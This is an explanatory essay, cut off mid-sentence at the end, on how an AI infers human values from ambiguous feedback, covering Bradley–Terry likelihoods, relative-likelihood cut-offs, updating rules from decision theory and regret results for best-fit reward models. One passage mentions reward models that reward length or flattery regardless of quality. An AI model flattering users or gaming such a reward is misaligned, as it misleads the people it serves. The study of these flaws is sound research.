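# How an AI should treat unlikely reward hypotheses when it infers human values from ambiguous feedback

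## What can feedback tell an AI about human values, and what does it leave open?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to work out what people want from what they do and say, so that no programmer has to write it down. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or answer a number, with higher numbers for those the person values more. An AI system can then look for whatever scores highest. Writing such a rule by hand is hard even for simple tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to express success as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but people can watch two short clips and pick the better attempt. The paper's system learned from comparisons of this kind, and people had to judge less than 1% of what it did.

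Feedback nearly always fits more than one reward function. A user who keeps choosing the shorter answer may like brevity, or may have found the longer answers badly written. Each explanation is a reward hypothesis, meaning a candidate reward function. Some hypotheses fit the feedback badly, and the system has to decide how to treat them. It may discard the correct one if it rules them out too readily, but it may learn nothing it can use if it never rules any out.

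A system could avoid the question by copying what people do. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay from an online series on the subject, gives the usual reason for learning values instead. Imitation can at best match human performance, while a system that has learned what people care about could exceed it. The essay also warns that small errors in what a system maximises can lead to bad results, so the remaining ambiguity matters more as the system gets better at maximising.

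### From choices to rewards

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats most forms of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the person sees two options and picks one. In a demonstration, the person carries out the task, and the options are all the ways they could have done it. When someone pushes a robot's arm to correct it, the options are all the pushes they could have given. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. But except in comparisons, nobody observes the set of options, so the system has to assume one and may get it wrong.

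People also choose imperfectly, so Jeon and colleagues model the probability of choosing each option as proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. As β approaches infinity, mistakes vanish and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as any other. The feasible set is the set of reward functions that satisfy all these constraints.

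With two options and β set to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = reward of A − reward of B.

This is the logistic function of the reward difference. If the two rewards are equal, the person picks A half the time. A difference of 0.85 gives A a 70% chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the same formula from a more intuitive starting point. It assigns each item a positive "strength" and sets A's probability of winning to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^(reward) then yields the logistic form. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game in the same way.

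*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a messier process, so using the model does not require believing that human values are literally numbers that determine choices through a logistic curve. In that process, the labels also reflect fatigue, the task instructions and disagreement about values. Practitioners sometimes adjust the model to allow for mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters still make mistakes when one clip is obviously better, whereas the unadjusted formula has the error rate fall towards zero. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that even if real choices do not follow the model, fitting it to enough data yields the Bradley–Terry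 model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones.

The model lets a system score each reward hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability the hypothesis gives to the feedback actually received. This is easy to confuse with the probability that the hypothesis is true, which is harder to find. According to *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, only the ratio between two likelihoods can be interpreted. Maximum likelihood is the rule of choosing the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, call it the most common algorithm for learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it for InstructGPT, an early language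 model that OpenAI trained on human rankings. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a neural network to make the observed winners as probable as possible.

### Ten comparisons

Suppose an AI assistant answers ten questions from one user, about recipes, train times and spreadsheets. It answers each question twice, once briefly and once thoroughly, and the user picks the brief answer in seven cases out of ten. (This user is a little unusual. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised fine-tuning, every extra 100 characters of conversation raised the odds that a model came out ranked best by 15%.)

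This example uses only five reward hypotheses to keep the arithmetic simple. Under them, the user's chance of picking the brief answer is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, and it is the same for every question. By the Bradley–Terry formula, each chance corresponds to a difference in reward between the brief and thorough answers. If the ten choices are independent, the likelihood of a hypothesis is its chance of "brief" raised to the seventh power, times its chance of "thorough" cubed. For the 0.7 hypothesis, that is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ = 0.0824 × 0.027, or about 0.0022.

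| Chance of picking brief | Reward of brief minus reward of thorough | Likelihood of 7 brief, 3 thorough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.20 | 0.000478 |
| 0.7 | +0.85 | 0.002224 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.000977 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.000075 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.00000007 |

All the likelihoods are tiny because any particular sequence of ten choices is improbable. Seven "briefs" and three "thoroughs" can come in 120 different orders, so multiplying the whole column by 120 gives the likelihoods of the count alone. This leaves the ratios between the hypotheses unchanged.

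The 0.7 hypothesis fits best. The hypothesis that the user has no preference comes second, ahead of the one that says they strongly like brevity. A user who chose by tossing a coin would pick "brief" exactly seven times in about 12% of such sessions. The 0.1 hypothesis fits far worse, but it still gives the record a probability above zero, so the ten choices have not strictly ruled it out.

### Noise, which more data cures

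Part of the remaining doubt comes from noise, because the user's choices vary from one occasion to the next and ten choices are a small sample. More comparisons of the same kind reduce this doubt. The ten choices so far are about 2.3 times as likely under the 0.7 hypothesis as under the no-preference hypothesis. If the user picked the brief answer 70 times out of 100, that ratio would be about 3,700.

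Zhu and colleagues give a general version for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the maximum-likelihood weights is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of comparisons and d here is the number of features. A hundred times as much data cuts the bound to a tenth. However, they measure error only along features in which the compared answers differed. If no pair differed in some feature, the bound still holds even when the weight on that feature is very wrong.

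Real feedback is very noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement will be carelessness, which averages out, but some must come from lasting differences between people. A reward model that assumes a single set of values will treat those differences as noise too, even though they do not average out.

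A certain amount of noise in a user's choices is useful. A user who never slipped would pick brief answers ten times out of ten, whether they slightly preferred them or detested long ones. When the user does sometimes slip, a split such as seven to three shows how strong the preference is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise narrow down the reward further than noiseless ones, which reveal only an order. They add that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

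### Equivalence, which more of the same data does not cure

The other kind of ambiguity remains however much data of the same sort the AI collects. It arises when two reward hypotheses are likelihood-equivalent, meaning that they give all the available feedback the same probability, so the feedback provides no evidence for one over the other.

The simplest case is an added constant. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer doesn't change the differences between rewards, so it doesn't change the Bradley–Terry probabilities either. The constant can even differ between questions, since the user only compares answers to the same question. Researchers therefore set the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to average zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, and Zhu and colleagues required the weights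 to sum to zero. These conventions are harmless because adding a constant doesn't change which answer to a question is best.

The user's choices don't reveal the scale of the rewards, because in the formula with β, only the product of β and the reward difference affects the choice. A user with a mild preference (a difference of 0.85) and β = 1 will pick the brief answer 70% of the time, and so will a user who cares twice as much but chooses half as reliably (β = 0.5). The system doesn't need to know which is true to decide between two answers for this user, but it would matter if the system had to weigh this user's wishes against somebody else's.

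Some hypotheses fit everything the user has done so far equally well but predict different choices later. For example, a second hypothesis could match the 0.7 hypothesis on every subject except medicine, giving the user a 0.7 probability of picking the brief answer elsewhere but only 0.1 on medical questions, where the user wants thorough answers. None of the ten questions was medical, so both hypotheses have the same likelihood, 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.002224. A thousand more questions about recipes and trains would not distinguish them, but a single medical question would. If the user picked the thorough answer, the second hypothesis would have given that choice a probability of 0.9 and the original only 0.3.

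*ResponseRank* (2025) recounts the long-known result that maximum likelihood can recover the Bradley–Terry rewards for a fixed list of items, up to a constant, provided a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If no comparisons link two groups of items, the data don't determine the rewards of one group relative to the other. A neural network will still score medical answers that were never compared with other kinds of answers, but those scores come from how the network happens to generalise.

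In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately created training data that fitted two values equally well. They wrote chat transcripts expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect a liking for either affordable things or American things. They took two copies of a small language model and first trained each on documents that explained the preferences by a different one of these values. Both copies then received identical training on the transcripts. Afterwards, the copy given the affordability explanation consistently favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other leaned towards pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The earlier training therefore determined which value each copy drew from the same cheese data. The researchers call this a toy case, but there is no obvious reason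 why ordinary preference data should be free of the same problem.

Reward models for chatbots seem to have a similar problem. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) draws on earlier work to describe "reward confusion", in which limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives, and cites models that reward length or flattery regardless of quality. These hypotheses usually predict nearly, but not exactly, the same feedback, because longer answers are sometimes not better. *PRISM-X* found that, with length held constant, an answer's specificity was the strongest predictor of how highly people rated it. The researchers could find this only because their data included answers that were long but not specific, or specific but not long.

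Demonstrations also leave the reward ambiguous. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on inferring rewards from observed behaviour, identified "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that the same behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. Skalse and colleagues later worked out, for several kinds of feedback, exactly which changes to the reward are undetectable even with infinite data.

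They also show that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same result in the intended use. The added constant passes this test, and so does most of the ambiguity in demonstrations, as long as the system acts in the environment where it learned. A new environment can change this. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal chance. A demonstrator who maximises expected reward reveals at most the average value of the two, so rewards of 1 and 1 fit the demonstrations exactly as well as rewards of 101 and −99. If the environment changes so that the second outcome always follows, the action is worth 1 on one hypothesis and −99 on the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the odds of the outcomes have changed, we can choose any values for the actions in the new environment and find a reward function that produces them while fitting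 the old demonstrations perfectly. The proof needs rewards that depend on where an action leads, and the result is weaker for simpler reward functions. For the assistant, the first medical question corresponds to the new environment.

### Three policies

The assistant now has six hypotheses, the original five and the twin, and has to decide which to carry forward.

The best-fit policy keeps only the hypotheses with maximum likelihood. Here those are the 0.7 hypothesis and its twin, although a system that trains a single reward model will end up with just one of them, without any evidence for the choice. The keep-all policy keeps every hypothesis the feedback does not rule out, here all six, and treats them equally. The relative-likelihood policy grades or trims the set of hypotheses by how well each one fits compared with the best. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*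 (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a single cut-off that keeps practically everything when it is near 0 and only the maximum-likelihood prediction when it is 1. The twins have equal likelihoods, so none of the three policies can use likelihood to tell them apart.

Judging a policy requires knowing its coverage, which is how often the sets it keeps contain the truth. Coverage describes the policy over many users, since for any one user the truth is either in the set or not. The sets are overconfident if they contain the truth less often than the system assumes. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, illustrate this danger with ten tosses of a fair coin. The best-fitting chance of heads was 0.6, and a narrow set around that value missed the true 0.5. The sets are calibrated if their coverage matches the stated level. If the assistant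 kept sets for a thousand users and announced 90% coverage, about 900 of those sets should contain the hypothesis that is true of the user.

High coverage is easy to get by keeping every hypothesis, so among calibrated sets, smaller ones are better. Löhr and colleagues (2025) measure a set's size by how far apart its predictions lie. On everyday questions, the predictions in the assistant's full set range from a 0.1 to a 0.9 chance that the user wants the brief answer, a width of 0.8. A set with only the 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 hypotheses has a width of 0.4.

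A set of hypotheses is vacuous when it is so wide that it settles no question or choice. The full set of six is vacuous about which answer to give, because under one hypothesis the user nearly always wants brevity and under another the user hardly ever does. But whether a set is too wide depends on the question. A set with only the 0.7 hypothesis and its twin settles how to answer a question about train times, but not one about chest pain.

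## What does relative likelihood measure, and how does it connect the three policies?

A likelihood such as 0.002224 is informative only when compared with the likelihood of another hypothesis. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the rule for this comparison the law of likelihood in 1965, and the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards and the statistician Richard Royall later built accounts of evidence on it. Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a blog post that argues against these accounts, gives the usual statement of the law, that data support hypothesis H1 over H0 exactly when they are more probable under H1. In many versions, including Royall's, the ratio of the two probabilities also measures the strength of the support. By that measure, the user's ten choices favour the 0.7 hypothesis over the no-preference hypothesis by about 2.3 to 1.

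Royall separated three questions that people ask about data: how to interpret it as evidence, what to believe, and what to do. The likelihood ratio addresses only the first. What to believe also depends on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. If no-preference users outnumber 0.7 users ten to one, then after the ten choices this user is still more than four times as likely to have no preference as to be a 0.7 user. What to do depends also on how harmful each mistake would be. An answer that is too brief can do far more harm when the question is about chest pain than when it is about a train.

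The law also needs hypotheses that give the data a definite probability, which statisticians call simple hypotheses. Error Statistics points out that keeping to these, as Royall generally does, already restricts the account. The five reward hypotheses are simple, but "the user prefers brief answers" is not, because it covers every hypothesis above 0.5, including 0.7 and 0.9, and these give the ten choices different probabilities.

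### Measuring every hypothesis against the best fit

With many hypotheses, it is easier to compare each one with the best than to compare every pair. The relative likelihood of a hypothesis h is

γ(h) = L(h) / max L,

where L(h) is its likelihood and max L is the highest likelihood of any hypothesis under consideration. The best-fitting hypothesis has γ = 1 and a hypothesis that the data rule out has γ = 0. Löhr and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, trace the idea to the statistician Allan Birnbaum in 1962. A cut-off α then defines the kept set as all hypotheses with γ(h) ≥ α.

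The cut-off α puts the three policies on one scale. Best fit is at α = 1, and keep-all is just above 0, where the cut-off removes only the hypotheses that the data have made impossible. Lowering the cut-off can add hypotheses but never remove any.

For the assistant's user, the values are as follows.

| Chance of picking brief | γ | Best fit (α = 1) | α = 1/8 | α = 1/32 | Keep all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
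| 0.9 | 0.215 | dropped | kept | kept | kept |
| 0.7 | 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 0.5 | 0.439 | dropped | kept | kept | kept |
| 0.3 | 0.034 | dropped | dropped | kept | kept |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | dropped | dropped | dropped | kept |
| Number kept | | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The table leaves out the twin of the 0.7 hypothesis, which differs only on medical questions and also has γ = 1.

The cut-offs 1/8 and 1/32 are Royall's conventional benchmarks, which he explained with two urns. One contains only white balls, and the other is half white and half black. Someone picks an urn and draws from it repeatedly, replacing the ball each time. A white ball is twice as probable from the all-white urn, so three in a row favour that urn by 8 to 1 and five in a row by 32 to 1. Royall called 8 fairly strong evidence and 32 strong evidence. Edwards commonly used a limit of two units on the natural log scale,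 which is a relative likelihood of e^(−2), or about 0.135. For this user, that limit keeps the same three hypotheses as 1/8.

The 0.3 hypothesis barely passes the lower cut-off of 1/32 (about 0.031), with a γ of 0.034. If the user picked the brief answer once more, its γ would fall to about 0.014 and it would be excluded. Any sharp cut-off will produce close cases like this, and the law of likelihood does not imply that 1/32 is the right one.

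The same cut-off also becomes stricter as data accumulate. If the user kept choosing in the same proportions, the no-preference hypothesis would have a γ of 0.19 after 20 choices and 0.085 after 30. At that point, a cut-off of 1/8 would leave only the 0.7 hypothesis. This is desirable if the choices are independent and one of the hypotheses is correct, but the effect is drastic in large datasets. Over 10,000 comparisons, a hypothesis that gives each choice a probability just 0.1% lower than the best fit does has a γ of about 0.00005.

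The value of γ also depends on which rival hypotheses are on the list. Barnard, another statistician, pointed out in a 1972 review of Hacking's book that there is always a rival hypothesis that things had to turn out exactly as they did. In the assistant's case, under this hypothesis the user wanted brevity on exactly those seven questions and thoroughness on the other three, and never slips. Its likelihood is 1, so adding it to the list would cut the γ of the 0.7 hypothesis from 1 to 0.0022, and all five original hypotheses would fall below 1/32. Royall could reply that the record does favour this odd hypothesis as evidence, and that we disbelieve it for other reasons. That reply is fair, but it doesn't help a system that decides what to keep by γ alone. Such a system needs a sensible list, and a large neural network that can memorise its training data comes close to having Barnard's rival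 on its list.

With neural networks, nobody can list all the hypotheses and check each one. Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to cluster around the best fit, so training several of them doesn't solve this. Löhr and colleagues instead stopped training each network when it reached a different relative likelihood between α and 1. They also started the networks with strong biases towards different answers, so that the set would begin wide and narrow with training. This often takes too much computation for the largest models. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) keeps the same definition of the plausible set but reduces the computation by avoiding retraining. Both methods only approximate the set that the cut-off defines.

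### The same choice in decision theory

Economists face a problem much like the assistant's. Someone who can't settle on one probability distribution may hold a set of them, called a credal set. Economists call its members priors, because the person holds them before the news arrives. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) uses urns whose contents people know only in part as its motivating examples. Draws from an unchanging urn eventually reveal its mixture, but if someone keeps replacing some of the balls in a way that nobody understands, even a long record of draws leaves the next one uncertain.

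In the standard model, maxmin expected utility, the person judges each action by its lowest expected value across the set of priors. When new information arrives, they first decide which priors to keep, then update those by Bayes' rule. A reward hypothesis can serve as a prior because it assigns probabilities to both the feedback received and future choices.

*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defines the counterpart of the best-fit policy, a maximum-likelihood rule under which a person keeps only the priors that gave the news the highest probability. The counterpart of keep-all is full Bayesian updating, under which the person updates every prior and discards only those that gave the news a probability of zero. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) grounds this second rule in preferences. Heyen traces full Bayesian updating to earlier work by Fagin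 and Halpern and by Jaffray, and the maximum-likelihood rule to the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence.

Epstein and Schneider's own rule is a likelihood-ratio cut-off. The person keeps a prior if the probability it gave the data is at least a fixed fraction of the highest probability any prior gave. Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, stresses that this makes learning depend on rejecting priors after seeing the data. Rejection need not be final, because Epstein and Schneider allow the set of priors to grow again when new information is surprising in light of the past.

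After the assistant's user has made ten choices, a cut-off of 1/8 excludes the 0.3 hypothesis. If the user then picks the thorough answer four times in a row, the record contains seven choices of each kind. The no-preference hypothesis now fits best, the 0.3 hypothesis returns with a γ of about 0.30, and the 0.9 hypothesis drops out. A rejected hypothesis can return only if the system has kept it and scores it against the whole record, which here means all fourteen choices.

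Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposed another way to go between the extremes. Let C be the whole set of priors, C\* the part of it that fits the news best, and w a number from 0 to 1. The person keeps every mixture

w × p + (1 − w) × q, with p from C\* and q from C,

and updates each one by Bayes' rule. With w = 0 this is full Bayesian updating, and with w = 1 it is the maximum-likelihood rule. In between, the whole set shrinks towards its best-fitting part, so a badly fitting prior moves closer to the best fit instead of disappearing.

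The cut-off and the contraction can keep different sets. Take the 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 hypotheses together with all their mixtures. A half-and-half mixture of two hypotheses describes a user whose type was decided by a coin toss before the first question. With w = 1/2, Cheng's rule keeps the mixtures that give the 0.7 hypothesis at least half the weight. The 0.5 and 0.3 hypotheses can therefore each have up to half, although the user's choices are 13 times as probable under the 0.5 hypothesis as under the 0.3 hypothesis. A cut-off of 1/2 instead lets a mixture give up to 89% of its weight to the 0.5 hypothesis but only 52% to the 0.3 hypothesis.

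This changes the predictions. After updating, the lowest chance that the user picks the brief answer next is about 0.64 under the contraction and 0.54 under the cut-off. No choice of w and α makes the two sets match, except where both rules keep everything or both keep only the best fit. The contraction always sets the same upper limit on the probability of each hypothesis, while the cut-off sets a higher limit for the better-fitting one.

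Cheng attributes the difference to the shape of the initial set, which affects the contraction in a way that it does not affect a cut-off. Letting the shape matter makes sense for a person who has thought hard about their initial set and takes it seriously. It seems less attractive for reward learning, where the initial set is usually whatever a programmer or a network architecture happened to supply.

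### The axioms behind the rules

The economists justify these rules by axioms about how preferences after learning something should be consistent with plans made beforehand. Suppose that after learning that event E occurred, a person is indifferent between an uncertain action and a safe payment worth x. Before the news, they consider a plan that gives them the uncertain action if E occurs and a consolation prize if it doesn't. If they have a single prior, replacing the uncertain action with x makes no difference to them, whatever the prize is. But if they judge plans by the worst case in a set of priors, whether the swap makes a difference depends on the prize, because the prize affects which prior is the worst case.

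Pires's axiom sets the prize equal to x and requires the person to value the whole plan at x. To see why this protects unlikely priors, let v be the value of the uncertain action under some prior, given E. Under that prior, the plan is worth

P(E) × v + (1 − P(E)) × x,

which is below x only when v is below x. The size of P(E) makes no difference to that, so a prior can't lose its say merely because it made E improbable. If every prior gives E some chance, the axiom leads to full Bayesian updating.

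Gilboa and Schmeidler set the prize to the best possible outcome. The prior that makes E most probable then tends to give the lowest value, because it leaves the smallest chance that E fails to occur and the prize is won. Only the best-fitting priors matter, which gives the maximum-likelihood rule. Pires summarises their argument as saying that the rule reflects disappointment that E occurred.

Cheng found that the best outcome is not always good enough for this to work, and gives an example with three states. E covers states 1 and 2, and a bet pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The set contains three priors and all their mixtures. The even prior gives each state a probability of 1/3. The other two give state 3 a probability of 1/2 and put the rest entirely on state 1 or entirely on state 2. The even prior fits best because it gives E a probability of 2/3, while the other two give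 it 1/2. With a prize of 1 in state 3, the lowest value of the plan is 1/2, which comes from the prior that rules out state 1. The even prior gives the lowest value only once the prize reaches 2, or 4 if the bet pays 2 instead of 1. By requiring a "sufficiently good" prize that depends on the bet, Cheng obtained the first set of axioms for maximum-likelihood updating that covers maxmin preferences in general.

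The contraction rule comes from weakening both requirements. With a prize of x, the person may value the plan at x or less. With a sufficiently good prize, they must value it at least as highly as the corresponding plan with the safe payment. These two conditions place the updated beliefs between the best-fitting priors and the full set. A further axiom requires that if two uncertain actions are equally good beforehand under both kinds of prize, they stay equally good after E. Of the rules that meet the first two conditions, only contraction also satisfies this axiom; likelihood-ratio cut-offs violate it. The last axiom compares different events and makes w the same for all of them.

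Even so, the person will sometimes abandon a plan that looked best beforehand. Cheng notes that no updating rule for such preferences can avoid this in general unless it lets the choice depend on events that didn't happen or on which other actions are available.

It is hard to say how much these axioms should count for an AI that infers human values. They test whether choices are consistent with one another, and a system can satisfy all of them while keeping only false hypotheses. Disappointment at a missed prize is also a strange reason for software to discard a theory of what its user wants. Pires makes an argument that applies better to an AI. She admits that some will find it extreme to keep priors that gave the observed event a very small probability, but argues that a cautious person wouldn't reject a prior without being sure that it is false. An AI could be cautious in the same way,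 though the argument doesn't show how to proceed when almost nothing is certain.

A case that Cheng takes from earlier work on persuasion shows how such caution can do harm when somebody else controls the evidence. The state is low or high with equal odds. A receiver can play safe and get 2, or bet on "low" and get 3 if right and −1 if wrong. A sender wants to discourage the bet and sends messages through one of two devices, but neither party knows which. Under the first device, one of the messages proves that the state is low. Under the second, the same message leaves a 1/4 chance that the state is high, but the sender can make it as rare as they like, say 1% of the time, against 33% under the first device.

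If the receiver keeps both possibilities, the bet is worth only 2 in the worst case, no more than playing safe, so the receiver plays safe, as the sender wants. If the receiver contracts even slightly towards the likelier device, the bet looks strictly better and the receiver takes it. However, the sender can adjust the scheme so that both devices produce the message 20% of the time. The two possibilities are then likelihood-equivalent, so the receiver keeps both under all the rules, and the sender still does better than with any single device that the receiver understands.

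Laboratory evidence on which rule people follow is limited and doesn't favour any one rule. Cheng reanalyses an experiment by Liang (2021), in which people valued bets after receiving signals of unknown accuracy. When the bet was on the state that was likelier from the start, they valued it less after good news, and more after bad news, than when the signal had a known, average accuracy. In Cheng's model, this means a w below 1/2 after good news and above 1/2 after bad news, so no fixed w fits both results. But both also look like under-reaction to a signal that people don't trust. Cheng also cites an experiment by Ngangoué (2021) in which a sizeable group followed the maximum-likelihood rule, and a social-learning experiment in which people seemed to revise their initial beliefs in response to what they observed. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* proposes a different model, in which people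 hold one benchmark prior and use maximum likelihood to replace it with another from a set of plausible priors. This model can accommodate most of the common biases in probabilistic reasoning, but that flexibility also makes it harder to refute.

### Trimming and grading

A cut-off either keeps or excludes each hypothesis. With a cut-off of 1/8, the 0.5 hypothesis (γ = 0.439) and the 0.9 hypothesis (γ = 0.215) count as much as the best fit, while a hypothesis with a γ of 0.12 is excluded. Grading instead uses γ as each hypothesis's degree of plausibility.

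Wasserman (1990), Walley and Moral (1999) and Denoeux (2014) developed versions of grading. Denoeux derived his version from three principles, which Löhr and colleagues list. First, the data should matter only through the likelihoods. Second, combining the grades with a prior should give the ordinary Bayesian answer. It does, because dividing every likelihood by the same number doesn't affect the result. Third, the grades should commit the system to no more than the first two principles require.

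Grades are not probabilities, so they don't have to add up to 1. The five in the example add up to about 1.69. The plausibility of a claim is the highest γ among the hypotheses that make it true, rather than their sum. "The user prefers brief answers" has a plausibility of 1, "the user prefers thorough answers" has 0.034, and "the user has no preference" has 0.439. This rule also assigns a plausibility to the composite claims that the law of likelihood does not cover.

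The theory also assigns each claim a degree of belief, which is 1 minus the plausibility of its denial. For "prefers brief answers" that is 1 − 0.439, or about 0.56, and for "prefers thorough answers" it is 0. The theory uses the highest value rather than the sum, so adding near-copies of a hypothesis hardly changes the results. Economics has its own updating rules for measures like these, which don't add up as probabilities do. In *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021), the contraction ranges between two of these rules, the Dempster–Shafer rule and the Fagin–Halpern rule.

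A system that needs ordinary probabilities can turn the grades into a credal set. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with three possible data points and four training sets. The highest likelihoods for the points are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing each by the largest, 0.8, gives grades of 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The credal set contains every distribution that gives each point no more probability than its grade.

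If we apply the same construction to the five reward hypotheses, the 0.3 hypothesis can have a probability of at most 3.4%, and the chance that the user picks the brief answer next lies between about 0.60 and 0.74. Trimming at 1/8 gives a range of 0.5 to 0.9. The first range is narrower but not necessarily better, because the construction caps each hypothesis separately, so its result does depend on how the possibilities are divided into hypotheses. If the list had three near-copies of the no-preference hypothesis, each could have a probability of up to 44%, and the lower end of the range would fall to 0.5 or slightly below.

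Grading loses less information than trimming, because the γ of a hypothesis is also the highest cut-off it would pass. A system that stores the grades can trim later and use different cut-offs for different decisions. The assistant might use 1/8 when the user asks for a recipe and 1/32 when they ask about the dose of a drug. The lower cut-off would bring back the hypothesis that this user usually wants the thorough answer.

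## How does keeping only the best-fitting reward hypothesis make an AI overconfident?

An AI that follows the best-fit policy treats the best-fitting reward as true, however little evidence separates it from the alternatives. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows the danger with three actions whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first action with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

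The thousand comparisons determine the difference in reward between the first two actions quite precisely. The third action is compared with the first only once, and it wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, the best-fitting hypothesis ranks it above the first. A greedy system, which picks the action with the highest fitted reward, then picks the third action and gets a reward of 0 instead of 1. Regret is the reward lost compared with choosing the best action. It is 1 when the third action wins, so the expected regret is about 0.27.

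The true hypothesis fits this misleading record only slightly worse than the best one. It gave the stray label a probability of 0.27, and no hypothesis can give it more than 1, so its γ is about 0.27, or a little less because it fits the other thousand labels imperfectly. A cut-off of 1/8 would usually have kept the true hypothesis.

### The theorem

The same researchers, Zhu and colleagues, had already proved a more general result in 2023. They constructed a problem with four actions in which the greedy system's expected regret is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons, while a more cautious system's regret shrinks towards zero as comparisons are added. Each action's reward is the sum of its features' values. Feature X is worth −1 and feature Y is worth 0.1, but the system has to learn both values.

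| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | X and Y | −0.9 | n − 1 with a2 |
| a2 | X | −1 | n − 1 with a1, one with a3 |
| a3 | neither | 0 | one with a2 |
| a4 | Y | 0.1 | none |

Since a1 and a2 differ only in Y, comparing them shows what Y is worth. That is enough to judge a4 against a3, although nobody compares a4 with anything. The only evidence about X is the comparison of a2 with a3. a3 is the better action, but the person picks a2 with probability 0.27, and the best fit then gives X a large positive value. This makes a1 look better than a4, and a2 better than a3. The greedy system therefore picks a1 or a2 and has a regret of at least 1. Multiplying by 0.27 gives an expected regret of about 0.27, well above the 0.1 in the theorem.

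The statement covers every n above 1, but the proof only argues for n above 500. This gap looks harmless, because a single label is as likely to be misleading in a small dataset as in a large one.

The cautious system is pessimistic and scores each action by its lowest reward across a set of hypotheses around the best fit. The set is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others. Near its maximum, the log-likelihood falls roughly with the square of the distance, so the set resembles what a relative-likelihood cut-off would keep. In the example, the set still contains hypotheses in which X is very bad, so a1 and a2 get low scores. The value of Y is well known, so the lowest score for a4 is close to its true reward. The system picks a4 or, while it is still unsure that Y is worth anything, a3, in which case it loses only 0.1 in reward.

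For rewards with d features, Zhu and colleagues bound the pessimistic system's regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ))/n) × (a coverage factor).

The coverage factor measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best action. In the example it is √(n/(n − 1)), which is close to 1. The paper also proves that no method can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor across all problems with equally good coverage.

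As the 2024 paper explains, the standard result that maximum likelihood finds the true rewards, up to a constant, given unlimited data holds when each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed. The counterexamples don't contradict this result, because the rare pair's share shrinks as the dataset grows. In one version, each comparison has a 1/n chance of involving the rare pair. The pair then comes up exactly once with a probability of about 0.37, and 0.37 × 0.27 is about 0.10, which is why this version's theorem guarantees a regret of 1 with a probability of at least 0.09.

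The result therefore depends on how often people compare the rare pair. In the three-action example, three comparisons of the first and third actions would cut the chance of picking the third from 27% to about 18%, and eleven would cut it to about 5%. A million more comparisons of the first and second would leave it at 27%.

### Why a good average fit offers no protection

Developers usually check a reward model by its average error on comparisons like those in the training data. Suppose the system in the three-action example limits reward differences to 5. After the misleading label, it rates the third action 5 points above the first, when the correct rating is 1 point below. This error of 6 affects only one of 1,001 comparisons, so it adds about 0.006 to the average, but it makes the greedy system pick the third action every time.

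We can see what does limit the regret by writing r for the true reward, r̂ for the fitted reward, a\* for the best action and â for the chosen one. The greedy system chose â because r̂(â) is at least r̂(a\*), and it follows that

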